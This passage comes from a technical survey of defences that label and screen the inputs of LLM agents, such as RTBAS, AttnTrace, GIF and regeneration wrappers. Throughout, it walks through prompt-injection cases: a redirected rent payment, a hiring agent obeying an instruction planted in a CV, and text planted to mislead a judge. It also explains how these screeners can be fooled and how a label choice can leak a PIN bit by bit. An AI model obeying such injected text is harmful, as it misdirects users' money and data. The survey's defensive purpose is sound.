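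Without the correct answer to the original task, GPT-4o identified the decisive step in 14–17% of logs from automatically generated systems, depending on the method. Random guessing would score 19% on these logs, which have at most ten steps. On longer logs from a human-designed system, GPT-4o scored 4–9%, compared with 4% for guessing. On the longest logs, which run to 130 steps, its accuracy was close to zero. Having the correct answer helped, but the best score was only 26%.

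GPT-4o was much better at naming the responsible agent, and was right in just over half of the cases when it read the whole log at once. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found the same gap on logs from the hand-designed system, where GPT-4o named the right agent in 60% of cases but the right step in only 7%. A judge can therefore reach a correct general conclusion even when it relies on the wrong evidence.

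More recent results are somewhat better. *DeFA* (2026) tested step-by-step judging with three models on 184 Who&When logs, and the models found the exact step in 27.2%, 22.3% and 23.4% of the logs. About 60% of the answers were within three steps of the correct one. An answer that close may be good enough for a developer, but not for a security label, because a stranger's web page and the bank's record can be next to each other in the log.

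Who&When is only indirect evidence about security labels. Its judges looked for the most serious mistake, not for every input that influenced an action, and the human experts were unsure about 15–30% of their annotations. A successor, Who&When Pro, relies less on human opinion. Its creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, as *ReCast* (2026) describes. This produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes. But inserted errors can leave clues to their location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) identifies one agent system in the collection whose recorded reasoning stops at the inserted error, so a judge could locate the error without understanding it.

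### Plausible explanations and true ones

A judge that reads a record can tell which inputs a sensible agent would have used, but not which ones this agent used, so Shah calls such judgments correlational. His example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with an injected instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call only carried out a decision the agent had already made, even though it is the obvious step to blame.

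The same problem can produce a wrong label. When an e-mail tricks the agent into paying the landlord's old account, as in the earlier example, a judge can trace every digit to the bank's own record. That explanation is accurate but leaves out the e-mail. Zhong and colleagues point out that an injection can also be text that looks like nonsense, and a judge that searches for reasons may find none in it.

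When we ask a model which inputs influenced its answer, it generates new text from the context, the answer and our question. That text isn't guaranteed to describe the computation that produced the answer. A plausible explanation may be correct, but we can't tell from its wording alone.

To check a language model's explanation of which inputs mattered, a researcher has to compare it with a case where the cause is known. Shah regards such checks as essential for any attribution method. Most of the evidence for language-model judges doesn't meet this standard, because the correct answers come from people who read the same records. A judge that shares those people's intuitions will score well even if both are wrong about what influenced the model. Liu and colleagues state that their annotations describe the visible history and make no causal claim about the model's internal computation. Who&When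 Pro comes closer to the standard, because its creators changed a step and observed the outcome. Siddiqui and colleagues also come closer, because they designed each agent conversation so that the answer either needed the low-integrity document or didn't.

The truth of the model's explanation matters less when the model screens inputs before the agent acts. The RTBAS judge doesn't have to predict what the agent would have used from the full context. It only has to list enough material for the next step, because the program hides everything that the resulting label does not admit. In the example of the landlord's old account, the judge may miss the e-mail's influence and list only the request and the record. The agent then never sees the e-mail, so the e-mail can't lead it to pay the old account. If the judge instead ran after the agent had acted and missed the e-mail, it would attach a trusted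 label to a payment that the e-mail had redirected.

Another weakness of all three arrangements is that the model answering the question also reads the untrusted text. A web page could contain a sentence meant for the judge, such as "This page is background material and has no bearing on any payment." Forcing the judge to reply with a list of regions prevents it from doing anything else, but injected text can still affect which regions it lists.

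## Estimating influence from attention and gradients

Injected text can change a judge model's answer. Other estimators use numbers from inside a model's computation instead of asking a judge. Attention weights determine how much each position draws on earlier positions, and gradients measure how much the output would change if part of the input changed slightly. A program can use these numbers to score every token in the context, but it needs access to the model's internals, which companies that host closed models don't usually provide.

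### The attention screener in RTBAS

The second screener in RTBAS, the system that Zhong and colleagues built, scores inputs by attention. The program can't measure attention from a message that doesn't exist yet, so the agent first writes a draft of its next message from the full context. An open model then processes the context and the draft, and the program computes a score for each input token $i$ and output token $o$:

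$$A_{i,o} = \sum_{l,h} \left| a^{(l,h)}_{oi} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_o}{\partial a^{(l,h)}_{oi}} \right|.$$

Here $a^{(l,h)}_{oi}$ is the attention weight from $o$ to $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $\mathcal{L}_o$ is the loss on token $o$, which is high when the model assigns the token a low probability. Each product estimates how much the loss would change if that weight fell to zero. The sum therefore approximates the effect of masking the input token, without rerunning the model for every token. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.01 adds only 0.005 to the score, while a weight of 0.2 with a gradient of −3 adds 0.6.

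The program summarises these scores in six numbers per region: the region's share of the total score, its mean score relative to the whole input, and the 20th, 50th, 80th and 99th percentiles of its token scores. Longer regions tend to have larger shares, and the mean corrects for this. The 99th percentile can reveal a short, high-scoring passage in a long text, such as an account number on a page about dripping taps.

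A two-layer LSTM, a small neural network that processes a sequence step by step, takes the regions in order and predicts whether the output depends on each one. The remaining steps are the same as with the judge, and the agent writes its real message from the regions that remain visible.

Zhong and colleagues trained the LSTM on 40 labeled AgentDojo cases. It was right 85% of the time on the training data and 81% on the test data. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the share of regions that were relevant. If four out of five were irrelevant, a classifier that always answered "irrelevant" would score 80%. Accuracy also combines two errors with different effects, since keeping an irrelevant region may make the label too strict and dropping a relevant one may leave the agent without material it needs. On the privacy benchmark, this screener found the exact label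 less often than the judge.

Running the agent twice on AgentDojo's banking tasks raised the average time from 4.4 to 8.7 seconds and the average price from 1.5 to 2.8 cents, slightly less than with the judge.

Using a draft can also stop the agent from completing a task that it could complete with a judge. If the page about repairs persuades the agent to pay a false account, the draft contains that account number and the page gets a high score. The payment then becomes untrusted and fails the check, which protects the money but leaves the rent unpaid. A judge that lists only what the request needs would leave the page out and let the agent pay the right account. This may be one reason the agent completed slightly fewer tasks under attack with the attention screener than with the judge.

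### A small model in place of the agent's model

The agents in these experiments ran on closed models, so Zhong and colleagues took the attention scores from small open ones. They used OPT-125m for their first measurements and Phi-3-mini for the AgentDojo benchmark. The scores therefore describe how the small model would use the context to predict words that GPT-4o or Claude wrote.

To test whether such scores are informative, Zhong and colleagues collected 3,424 pairs of inputs and tool calls from AgentDojo runs. They labeled each pair as dependent or independent, partly by matching text patterns. They scored each input by dividing its highest token score by the highest in the whole context. Between 74% and 86% of the independent inputs scored below 0.2, depending on the agent. But so did 14% of the dependent inputs when the agent ran on GPT-4o, and 44% when it ran on Claude.

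Zhong and colleagues conclude that attention scores capture dependence effectively. The two distributions differ but overlap a great deal. Treating every score above 0.2 as an influence would miss one in seven of GPT-4o's dependencies and nearly half of Claude's, and would wrongly include 14–26% of the independent inputs. The LSTM uses more information than this single cut-off, so it should do better, but its accuracy for each agent is unknown.

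A second measurement, on 2,416 labeled examples, compared scores for the user's prompt with scores for tool results. When the agent followed an injected instruction, the scores shifted strongly towards the tool result that contained it. This suggests that the scores can detect the influence of plain commands. A small model is more likely to miss a dependence it can't reconstruct, such as an amount the agent calculated from three invoices or an instruction in a language the small model handles poorly.

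### Why raw attention weights mislead

Without the gradients, the scores would be less reliable. The attention weights of each head must add up to one, even when none of the tokens are relevant. In many models, a large share of the weight goes to the first token of the context, whatever it is, which is known as an attention sink. In an agent's context, that token typically belongs to the system message, so trusted text can appear influential regardless of its content. Many heads also give more weight to recent tokens, so a tool result that has just arrived may outscore the same text thirty messages earlier.

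Attention scores are also hard to interpret because, after the first layer, the vector at each position already contains information from other positions. If a head attends to the agent's last sentence, it may be collecting an account number that an earlier layer moved there from the web page. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *Jacobian Scopes* that attention scores don't directly measure the causal influence of input tokens.

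*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) identifies two problems with averaging attention over a whole text. Only a few tokens in an influential text receive high weights, so the text's average can be low, and when several texts support the same output, the attention is split among them. The second problem follows from the softmax formula. Suppose that one e-mail's account number contributes 9 to the sum in the denominator and everything else contributes 1 in total. The account number gets a weight of 9/10. If a second e-mail repeats the number, each copy gets 9/19, or 47%, and with ten copies each gets 9/91, or 10%. An attacker can therefore make every copy look unimportant by repeating the number in many e-mails.

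AttnTrace averages only the highest-scoring tokens in each text. It also repeats the measurement on random subsets of the texts, so that a copy sometimes appears without the other copies. On the question-answering dataset HotpotQA, with injected instructions added, its precision and recall were both 0.95, compared with 0.80 for an earlier method based on removing texts. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per case, while the earlier method took more than 100. Wang and colleagues also suggest using an open model such as Llama-3.1-8B when the original model is closed.

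AttnTrace starts from an output already known to be malicious and looks for the text that caused it. A labelling program must also handle outputs that no untrusted text influenced. It can deal with copied text more simply, by adding up the weights of all untrusted regions. Two copies then have a combined weight of 18/19, and a third copy increases that total.

### Influence measured in bits

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) starts from a definition of information flow instead of from attention. Its method, Geometric Information Flow, measures how much someone who sees the next token could learn about a small random disturbance of a region.

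A language model first turns each token into a vector called an embedding. GIF takes the embeddings $x_T$ of a region $T$ and adds a random vector $U$ to them, drawn from a normal distribution with variance $\tau$ in every coordinate. Everything else in the context stays the same. If $Y$ is the next token, the flow is the mutual information

$$I(U;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid U),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the disturbance never changes the probabilities of the next token, the flow is zero. If different disturbances lead to different tokens, the flow is large.

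An exact calculation would require averaging the model's output over every possible disturbance, so Štorek and colleagues approximate the model near the actual input. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the model's final hidden state with respect to the region's embeddings. A small disturbance $u$ moves the hidden state by about $Ju$. The output matrix $W$ turns hidden states into logits, the scores from which the model computes probabilities, so the logits move by about $WJu$.

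The effect of this movement on the probabilities depends on what they were. If $p$ is the vector of next-token probabilities, the softmax Fisher matrix

$$F = \operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

gives the sensitivity of the distribution to small changes in the logits. Combining these steps gives

$$M = J^\top W^\top F\, W J,$$

and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the disturbed and original distributions, a standard measure of how distinguishable they are, is about $\tfrac12 u^\top M u$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $M$ measure how strongly disturbances in different directions affect the next token.

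Finally, Štorek and colleagues replace the model with a simpler channel that multiplies $U$ by a fixed matrix and adds random noise. They choose the matrix so that small disturbances have the same effect as they do in the model. The mutual information of this channel has an exact formula, which they call the capacity. In bits, it is

$$\mathrm{Cap}_T(\tau) = \tfrac12 \log_2 \det(I + \tau M) = \tfrac12 \sum_i \log_2(1 + \tau\lambda_i) \;\le\; \frac{\tau}{2\ln 2}\sum_i \lambda_i.$$

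The sum on the right is the trace of $M$, which is much easier to estimate than the determinant. With $\tau = 1$ and eigenvalues 3 and 0, the capacity is $\tfrac12\log_2 4 = 1$ bit, and the trace bound is $3/(2\ln 2) \approx 2.16$ bits.

The number of bits depends on $\tau$, which the operator chooses. For the same eigenvalues, the capacity is 0.19 bits at $\tau = 0.1$ and 2.48 bits at $\tau = 10$. Changing $\tau$ can also change the order of two regions. A region with eigenvalues 1 and 1 has a lower capacity than the region above at $\tau = 0.1$, the same capacity at $\tau = 1$, and a higher one at $\tau = 10$. Ranking regions by their trace keeps the order fixed, because $\tau$ then multiplies every score by the same factor.

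*GIF* illustrates the measure with a hiring agent. The system message says to recommend only candidates with at least five years of Python and machine-learning experience. The candidate doesn't qualify, but their CV contains an instruction to recommend them at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. The measured flow into the recommendation is 82 bits from the injected instruction, 27 bits from the system message and 16 bits from the rest of the context. The agent broke the system message's rule despite the 27-bit flow, so a large flow means that an input mattered but not that the agent complied with it.

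### The local soundness theorem

The capacity describes the simplified channel, and the theorem relates it to the real model:

$$I(U;Y) \le \mathrm{Cap}_T(\tau) + o(\tau) \qquad \text{as } \tau \to 0^+.$$

The term $o(\tau)$ is an error that becomes negligible relative to $\tau$ as the disturbance shrinks. The proof first replaces the average disturbed distribution with the original $p$, which can only increase the estimate. For small $\tau$, the result is $\frac{\tau}{2}\operatorname{tr}(M)$ plus a negligible error. The capacity differs from $\frac{\tau}{2}\operatorname{tr}(M)$ by order $\tau^2$, which is also negligible. So for small enough disturbances, the capacity can underestimate the flow by at most $o(\tau)$.

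The theorem assumes that the model is almost linear near the actual input. Specifically, it requires a radius $r$ and a constant $K$ such that, for every disturbance $\delta$ of length at most $r$, the hidden state differs from its linear approximation by at most $K\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. Smooth networks satisfy this for some $r$ and $K$, but $r$ may be very small and $K$ very large, and *GIF* doesn't measure either for a real model. Some of the models in its experiments, such as GPT OSS, are mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks changes abruptly at certain points, so for these models $r$ can't exceed the distance to the nearest such point.

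Štorek and colleagues used Lean 4, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, to confirm that the theorem follows from its assumptions. This check doesn't confirm that a particular model meets those assumptions or that the software computes $M$ correctly, and *GIF* states that the proof doesn't verify any deployed model.

In practice, the system estimates the trace with Hutch++, a method based on random vectors, instead of computing the capacity. Building $J$ would take one backward pass through the model for each coordinate of the hidden state, which means 2,880 passes for GPT OSS 120B and 5,376 for Gemma 4 31B. For a random vector $z$ with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $z^\top M z$ equals the trace, and computing $Mz$ takes only one forward and one backward derivative calculation through the network.

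The trace estimate has its own error guarantee, which is an assumption in the Lean proof. To stay within a relative error $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, the method needs at least $2 + 4/(\varepsilon\sqrt{\delta})$ products, or 402 for an error of at most 10% with 99% probability. Štorek and colleagues used settings that required much less computation when they compared the estimates with exact values for 150 output tokens. At a sketch rank of 8, which sets how much work the method does, the estimated ranking of the source tokens had a correlation of 0.986 with the exact ranking. The scores had a relative error of 41%, and the error was still 36% at rank 64. The estimates are therefore good enough to rank inputs, but a policy that caps the number of bits would need more accurate values.

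### Replacement text and confident copying

An attacker replaces one text with another, and the new embeddings are usually far from the old ones. The theorem gives no bound for such a large change. It also gives no bound for deleting the page, which is what the removal and rerun tests examine. The theorem's "true flow" is the information that the next token carries about artificial noise, which may be a reasonable sign of the attacker's influence but is a different quantity.

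A small disturbance also misses inputs that matter because of what they don't contain. In the earlier example, the agent sends the flatmate a rent reminder unless the user's employer has given notice. Slightly disturbing the private mail, which contains no such notice, would barely change the reminder, so GIF could report almost no flow even though the reminder reveals that the user still has a job. *GIF* presents a similar measurement as a success. An agent turns private notes into a public comment that mentions a neighbour's name but not the home address. GIF assigns the address zero outflow, whereas attention in the last layer still gives it 9%. This result supports a claim about the comment's wording, but it doesn't prove that the comment would have been the same with any other address.

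The Fisher matrix creates another difficulty when the model is confident. The following calculation is a derivation from GIF's formulas and not a result that Štorek and colleagues report. Suppose the next digit of an account number can only be one of two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability $p$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the difference between the two logits with respect to the region's embeddings. Then $M$ has a single nonzero eigenvalue,

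$$\lambda = p(1-p)\,\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

Take $\lVert g\rVert^2 = 12$ and $\tau = 1$, so that an undecided model gives the 1 bit of the earlier example. If the logits remain equally sensitive while the model becomes more confident, the capacity almost disappears:

| Probability of the digit | $\lambda$ | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 bit |
| 0.99 | 0.119 | 0.081 bits |
| 0.9999 | 0.0012 | 0.0009 bits |

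Models are often most confident when they copy. If the agent copies a false account number from the page about repairs with high confidence, a small disturbance to the page doesn't change the digits, and the measured flow is tiny. Removing the page would reveal the influence, because the probability of those digits would drop sharply. A policy that treated a payment as trusted whenever the flow from untrusted text was below 0.01 bits could let this payment through.

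Ranking the regions helps because every region's score contains the same factor, $p(1-p)$. If the page moves the logits more than the bank's record does, the page still ranks first, however small both scores are. With a full vocabulary this is only approximate, but the small probability left for other tokens still reduces all the scores together.

*Jacobian Scopes* builds this correction into a method called Fisher Scope. It uses the same matrix $F$, finds the direction $u_1$ in which a change to the hidden state most affects the output, and scores each input token by $\lVert u_1^\top J_t\rVert$. Fisher Scope leaves the eigenvalue of $u_1$ out of the score, because it is the same for all input tokens and close to zero when the model is confident. This keeps the scores from all shrinking when the model is confident, but they no longer measure amounts of information. In tests that removed high-scoring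 tokens, Fisher Scope and a related method beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The tests covered word prediction and translation but not agents.

A ranking still isn't enough to determine a label, because some region always comes first, even if the page had no influence and the payment came entirely from trusted text. The program also needs a cut-off below which regions don't count as influences, and no cut-off is right for every output.

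Scores for different output tokens are also hard to combine. The model may assign similar probabilities to "Rent October" and "October rent" in the reference line but a probability near 1 to every digit in the account number. If the program added up the scores over the whole call, the reference line would dominate the total. Ranking the inputs separately for each token of the recipient and the amount would be better. Even then, the digits may come from the agent's own earlier explanation, which needs its own correct label.

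### How well GIF finds injected and private text

Štorek and colleagues tested GIF on three benchmarks with six open models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and GPT OSS families. AgentDojo and MSB contain prompt injections, and AgentDAM tests whether a browsing agent discloses private information on sites such as Reddit and GitLab. For each proposed action, they ranked the input tokens and measured the share of the top $k$ that belonged to an injection or to marked private data. Each run's score was the highest share among its actions.

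They then calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a run with a violation scores higher than a run without one. Guessing gives 0.5. The two baselines were a reimplementation of the RTBAS attention method and a simpler gradient method, which measures only the effect on the logit of the token the model wrote. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Method | AgentDojo, top 5 | AgentDojo, top 50 | MSB, top 5 | MSB, top 50 | AgentDAM, top 5 | AgentDAM, top 50 |
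|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIF | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Gradient of one logit | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Attention | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

GIF clearly beats attention on average, but for Gemma 4 31B on AgentDojo, attention matched GIF at the top 5 and beat it at every larger cut-off, with 0.94 against 0.80 at the top 50. The comparison may also be unfair to RTBAS, because the original RTBAS screener weights attention by gradients, uses every layer, and adds a trained classifier. Štorek and colleagues describe their baseline as raw attention, and in one example as attention in the last layer.

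The gradient of a single logit does almost as well as GIF. Most of the gain over attention therefore seems to come from using gradients, and little from the Fisher matrix, at least when only the ranking matters. GIF has a theorem that the simpler method lacks, but ranking inputs doesn't use the theorem's bound.

The abstract claims near-perfect recall without any further filter, but the published tables for this setting report AUROC and a related measure based on precision, which don't establish that claim. Any detector can reach perfect recall by raising enough alarms. With an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.75 on AgentDAM, this one would probably have to raise many false alarms to do so.

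The test also differs from assigning labels. The score counts only tokens that the benchmark has marked as injected or private, whereas a real system can only treat a whole page as untrusted, including its harmless parts. The benchmark's correct answer also depends on whether an attack succeeded rather than whether the text had an influence. In one AgentDojo run, an injection contained an instruction to forward a particular e-mail to an attacker's address. The agent wrote to that address but sent the details of a calendar event instead. The benchmark counts this as a failed attack. GIF traced 31% of the information in the recipient field to the injection, which is more useful for assigning a label than whether the attack succeeded.

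GIF found the important tokens more accurately than a judge, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. On samples from all three benchmarks, GIF's average AUROC was 0.87 and the judge's was 0.78. The average cost was 16 dollars for GIF and 148 dollars for the judge. The gap in AUROC was widest at the top 10 (0.87 against 0.74) and smallest at the top 50 (0.91 against 0.87).

Štorek and colleagues also combined the two approaches. GIF selects the one to three passages that most influenced a proposed action, and a language model sees those passages, the user's task and the action, then allows or denies it. Judges that received this selection performed between 0.97 and 1.22 times as well as the same judges with the full record. In the best case, they used 63–73% fewer tokens on AgentDojo and MSB. The small Qwen 3 8B benefited most, and with three passages it matched GPT-5.5 on both benchmarks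 at less than an eightieth of the judging cost. On AgentDAM the savings were only about 20%, because most of the record was a few large web pages that the judge still had to see. The judge again reads untrusted text in this arrangement, and GIF only limits how much.

### Transfer to other models

GIF needs gradients, so it can't run directly on a closed model. To test a stand-in, Štorek and colleagues used Qwen 3 0.6B to calculate the scores for AgentDojo runs by Qwen 3 32B and GPT OSS 120B. Qwen 3 0.6B is about 200 times smaller than GPT OSS 120B. With the same judge making the final decision, using the stand-in changed precision, recall and accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points.

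This is much better than the overlap between the OPT-125m scores would suggest, and it fits Siddiqui and colleagues' view that a small model could label the outputs of a large one. AttriBoT found that attributions from smaller models were less faithful. The two results are compatible because GIF's test measured the judge's decisions, not the scores. Two models can rank hundreds of tokens differently and still put the same injected sentence in the top three passages.

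The close agreement also raises a doubt about what the scores measure. Qwen 3 0.6B didn't make the larger models' decisions and couldn't have made many of them. If its scores work equally well, they may mainly reflect which passages resemble or would explain the action, rather than which ones the larger model used. Such scores are enough to find a plain injection that names an attacker's address. They could fail when the larger model follows a hint that the smaller one doesn't understand, and the label would then be too permissive. All the runs came from open models, so the experiment doesn't show how well the scores transfer to closed models such as Claude.

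### Graded labels

A lattice label does not distinguish a trace of influence from full control. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (May 2026, a month before *GIF*) proposes the graded labels mentioned earlier as one solution. Each output would carry a set of labels, each with an estimated amount of information. The idea comes from quantitative information flow, a branch of security research that measures leaks in bits. The paper also suggests measuring the causal effect of removing or changing inputs, and analysing the model's internal mechanisms to extract a simpler algorithm on which ordinary label tracking would work. It gives no procedure for any of the three, but GIF could supply numbers for the graded labels.

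In the rent example, the payment might carry 20 bits from the bank's record and 0.1 bits from the page about repairs, and the policy could ignore anything below 0.5 bits from untrusted sources. But the number of bits is a poor measure of the danger to integrity. An e-mail needs to supply only 1 bit to make the agent choose the landlord's old account over the current one, which redirects the whole payment. A long summary of a web page contains many more bits from an untrusted source and may be harmless.

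Bits are a more natural unit for confidentiality, but mutual information is an average, so it can hide a rare, large leak. Suppose an agent reveals a random eight-digit code in one of every thousand messages and nothing in the others. The code contains about 26.6 bits, so the average leak is only 0.027 bits per message, even though that one message reveals the whole code. Small leaks can also add up. A hundred e-mails that each reveal a different 0.1 bits of a document reveal 10 bits together. A system with graded labels would therefore have to keep a running total for each recipient, which can never fall.

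The limits would therefore have to depend on the sink. A bank could tolerate several bits of untrusted influence on the reference line of a payment but almost none on the recipient. For the recipient, the estimate would have to be accurate to well below 1 bit, even when the model gives every digit a probability close to 1.

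## Regenerating the output from the admitted inputs only

Every estimator described so far makes mistakes, and an attacker can cause some of them. If a system releases the agent's original output under an estimated label, each mistake can create a vulnerability. Siddiqui and colleagues avoid this by regenerating the output, and RTBAS uses the same principle. A fixed program removes every input that the chosen label doesn't admit, and the model writes the final output from what is left. The label then depends on what the model received, which a program can control, rather than on what the model used, which is hard to observe.

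### The wrapper and the RTBAS loop

Siddiqui and colleagues wrap four steps around an ordinary model:

1. Run the model on the prompt $x$ and the full context $C$ to get a first output $y$.
2. Compute the union label of $C$ and search for more permissive labels under which $y$ stays almost as probable.
3. Choose one of these labels, $L'$, and run the model again on $x$ and $C_{|L'}$ to get a new output $y'$.
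4. Return only $y'$, with the label $L'$.

RTBAS chooses the label before the agent writes its message:

1. A screener selects the regions that the next message needs.
2. The program joins their labels to get $\ell$.
3. It replaces everything that $\ell$ does not admit with a placeholder.
4. The model proposes tool calls from this redacted history.
5. For each call $t$, the program checks that $\ell \sqsubseteq P(t)$, and asks the user if the check fails.
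6. If the check passes or the user agrees, the program runs the call and gives the result the join of $\ell$ and the tool's own label.

In the rent example, the bank's record is the only private region and the page about repairs the only untrusted one, and send_money accepts labels up to (trusted, private). The two systems admit the same inputs whenever they choose the same label, so one table covers both:

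| Page about repairs | Regions the estimator selects | Inputs admitted | New payment call | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Request, record | Request, record | Landlord's account | Payment goes through |
| Harmless | Request, record, page | Everything | Landlord's account | Check fails needlessly |
| Gives a false account number | Request, record, page | Everything | False account | Check fails |
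| Gives a false account number | Request, record | Request, record | Landlord's account | Payment goes through |
| Either | Request | Request | No account number available | Rent stays unpaid |

The fourth row shows why the wrapper must discard the first output. If the page led the model to write the false account number, leaving out the page is an estimation error, and releasing the original call as trusted would send the money to the attacker. Because the model writes the call again without the page, the error improves the result, and the rent goes to the landlord.

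The published pseudocode for RTBAS appears to contain a mistake in how it handles the agent's reply to the user. It screens and redacts the history again before the reply, but never uses the result. Instead, it passes the unredacted history to the function that writes the reply, although that function's declared type accepts only redacted messages. If software followed the pseudocode literally, the reply could repeat the page's false account number under a trusted label, and a payment in the next turn could copy the number from the reply.

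### The safety argument

The argument that regeneration is safe has four premises:

1. The labels on the inputs are correct.
2. The program removes everything that $L'$ does not admit, including the first output and any notes the agent wrote from the full context.
3. The new run has no other access to the removed text.
4. Only the new output leaves the system, and it carries the label $L'$.

Take two contexts $C$ and $D$ that differ only in material that $L'$ does not admit. The model receives the same text in both cases, so it gives every possible output the same probability:

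$$C_{|L'} = D_{|L'} \;\Rightarrow\; p(y' \mid x, C_{|L'}) = p(y' \mid x, D_{|L'}).$$

If the program fixed $L'$ in advance, this would be noninterference for the output. None of the premises requires the estimator to be accurate. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore claim that the guarantee holds even when a document contains a prompt injection, because the system, not the model, enforces it.

The second premise is easy to violate in an agent. The wrapper never removes the prompt $x$, so the guarantee doesn't cover any confidential or untrusted text in $x$. Siddiqui and colleagues treat the model's previous outputs as documents in $C$, so each one needs its own label.

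The third premise limits how much stored computation the program can reuse. Vectors for text after a removed region may contain information from that region, so the program must recompute them.

If the estimator wrongly drops an input, the regenerated output can't contain anything from it, so the mistake reduces usefulness, not security. Siddiqui and colleagues measured the effect on usefulness in their 40 agent conversations with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. When the label could be improved, the regenerated answers scored higher than the originals by 0.005 with the smaller Llama-2 model and 0.025 with the larger one. When the answer needed the low-integrity source, regenerating without it lowered the score by 0.34 and 0.31, respectively.

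They also report that the average score rose from 0.77 to 0.85 with the smaller model and from 0.82 to 0.90 with the larger, and suggest that propagation can improve answers. These averages can't cover the same conversations, since a tiny gain in one group and a large loss in the other can't average out to a gain of 0.08. ROUGE-L is also a poor measure for payments, because one wrong digit in an account number barely changes the score.

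A loss of usefulness can still be harmful. If the estimator drops the bank's record, the model might invent an account number instead of reporting that it has none. The invented number would count as trusted, because the model wrote it from trusted inputs alone. The guarantee prevents untrusted text from influencing the account number, but it doesn't ensure that the number is correct.

Running a program on reduced inputs predates language models. Siddiqui and colleagues compare their method to secure multi-execution, which they credit to a 2010 paper by Dominique Devriese and Frank Piessens. That technique runs a program once per security level. The run that produces output for level $L$ receives real data only from levels at or below $L$ and dummy values for everything else. This makes any program secure, and a program that was already secure still produces correct results.

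In the rent example, secure multi-execution would run the agent once with a dummy in place of the web page, and only that run could make payments. The level of the output channel determines in advance which run supplies the output. The wrapper instead uses the full context to choose which reduced run to release, and this creates a leak.

### What the choice of label reveals

The estimator $E$ reads everything, including the inputs that the program later removes. The probability that the system releases the output $y'$ under the label $L'$ is therefore a product:

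$$\Pr(L', y' \mid x, C) = \Pr\bigl(E(x, C) = L'\bigr) \cdot p(y' \mid x, C_{|L'}).$$

Regeneration removes the restricted inputs from the second factor, but the first factor can still depend on them. The example and bound below follow from this formula; Siddiqui and colleagues do not report them.

Suppose a user says, "Remind my flatmate to pay her half of the rent, and if my account is overdrawn, tell her by how much." The balance is in a private record, and the policy allows only public text in e-mails. There are two cases:

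- *The account is in credit.* The first output is an ordinary reminder, which stays probable without the record. The program drops the record, the model writes the reminder again, and the e-mail goes out as public.
- *The account is overdrawn by 300 euros.* The first output mentions the amount, which becomes improbable without the record. The label stays private, and the check blocks the e-mail.

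The private record itself determines whether the program drops it. The reminder contains nothing from the record, but a flatmate who knows about the instruction can infer from the reminder's arrival that the account is in credit. She learns one bit if the account is equally likely to be in credit or overdrawn, and 0.47 bits on average if it is overdrawn one month in ten.

To bound the leak in general, consider an observer who may see material up to some label $n$. If $L' \sqsubseteq n$, the model wrote the output entirely from material that the observer may see anyway. If not, the observer sees no output. With the visible material held fixed, the observer's view $V$ can depend on the hidden material $S$ only through the choice of label, so

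$$I(S; V) \le I(S; L') \le H(L') \le \log_2 k,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $H$ is entropy and $k$ is the number of labels the estimator can choose from. The limit is 1 bit per call with two labels and 2 bits with the four labels of the rent example. In the synthetic records, where 14 documents produce 16,384 possible labels, it is 14 bits. The bound doesn't include timing, although the label search takes longer for some contexts than for others. RTBAS assumes an attacker who knows nothing about timing and can't directly observe the arguments or results of tool calls.

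Leaking one bit may be acceptable, but repeated calls can leak a whole secret. A four-digit PIN contains about 13.3 bits, so 14 yes-or-no answers are enough to find it. An attacker could send an e-mail instructing the judge to list the private record only if the PIN is above 5,000. If the judge follows the instruction, the presence or absence of an outgoing message reveals the answer, and the attacker can halve the range again with the next e-mail.

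Garby and colleagues found a similar problem in CaMeL, the defence that tracks labels while it runs a program written by a model. Whether the policy blocks a run can reveal one bit that depends on a secret. They regard a single such bit as unremarkable, since most information-flow systems tolerate it. But CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary retry loop that doesn't track labels, so an adaptive program can repeat the test until it extracts the whole secret. A regeneration system that tries again after every failed check has the same weakness.

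### Leaking labels in ordinary programs

Researchers knew before LLM agents existed that changing labels during a run can leak information. Buiras, Stefan and Russo (2014), in *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems*, studied systems that allow such changes to reject fewer harmless programs. Naively adding this feature to a system that tracks labels only at run time can open a high-bandwidth covert channel. Russo and Sabelfeld, in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis*, likewise argue that purely dynamic controls face a fundamental limit once labels can change. Buiras and colleagues designed an operation for changing labels safely, which the system can also apply automatically, and proved noninterference for the result.

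Garby and colleagues illustrate the danger with a conversation between a program and a model. The program sends a public message, then sends a second message only if a secret is true. If a tracker raised the conversation's label to secret when the second message went out, the label would reveal the secret, because the conversation would stay public if the secret were false. Their interpreter instead stops the program before the second message. It follows the no-high-upgrade rule, which prevents code that depends on a secret from raising the label of less restricted data. Selective propagation changes labels in the opposite direction, from restrictive to permissive, but the resulting label still depends on the secret.

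Programs also need to test labels, for example before sending an e-mail, and the result of a test can leak information about hidden inputs. Suppose those inputs determine whether some data is labeled "secret" or "top secret" in a given run. A test of whether the label is at most "secret" returns yes in the first case and no in the second, so a public result would reveal the difference. Garby and colleagues therefore give the result the label that the program tested against, which is "secret" here. The result of a test against "public" is public, but it reveals nothing because it is no in both cases. An older rule that didn't add the tested label was sound only for lattices with two labels.

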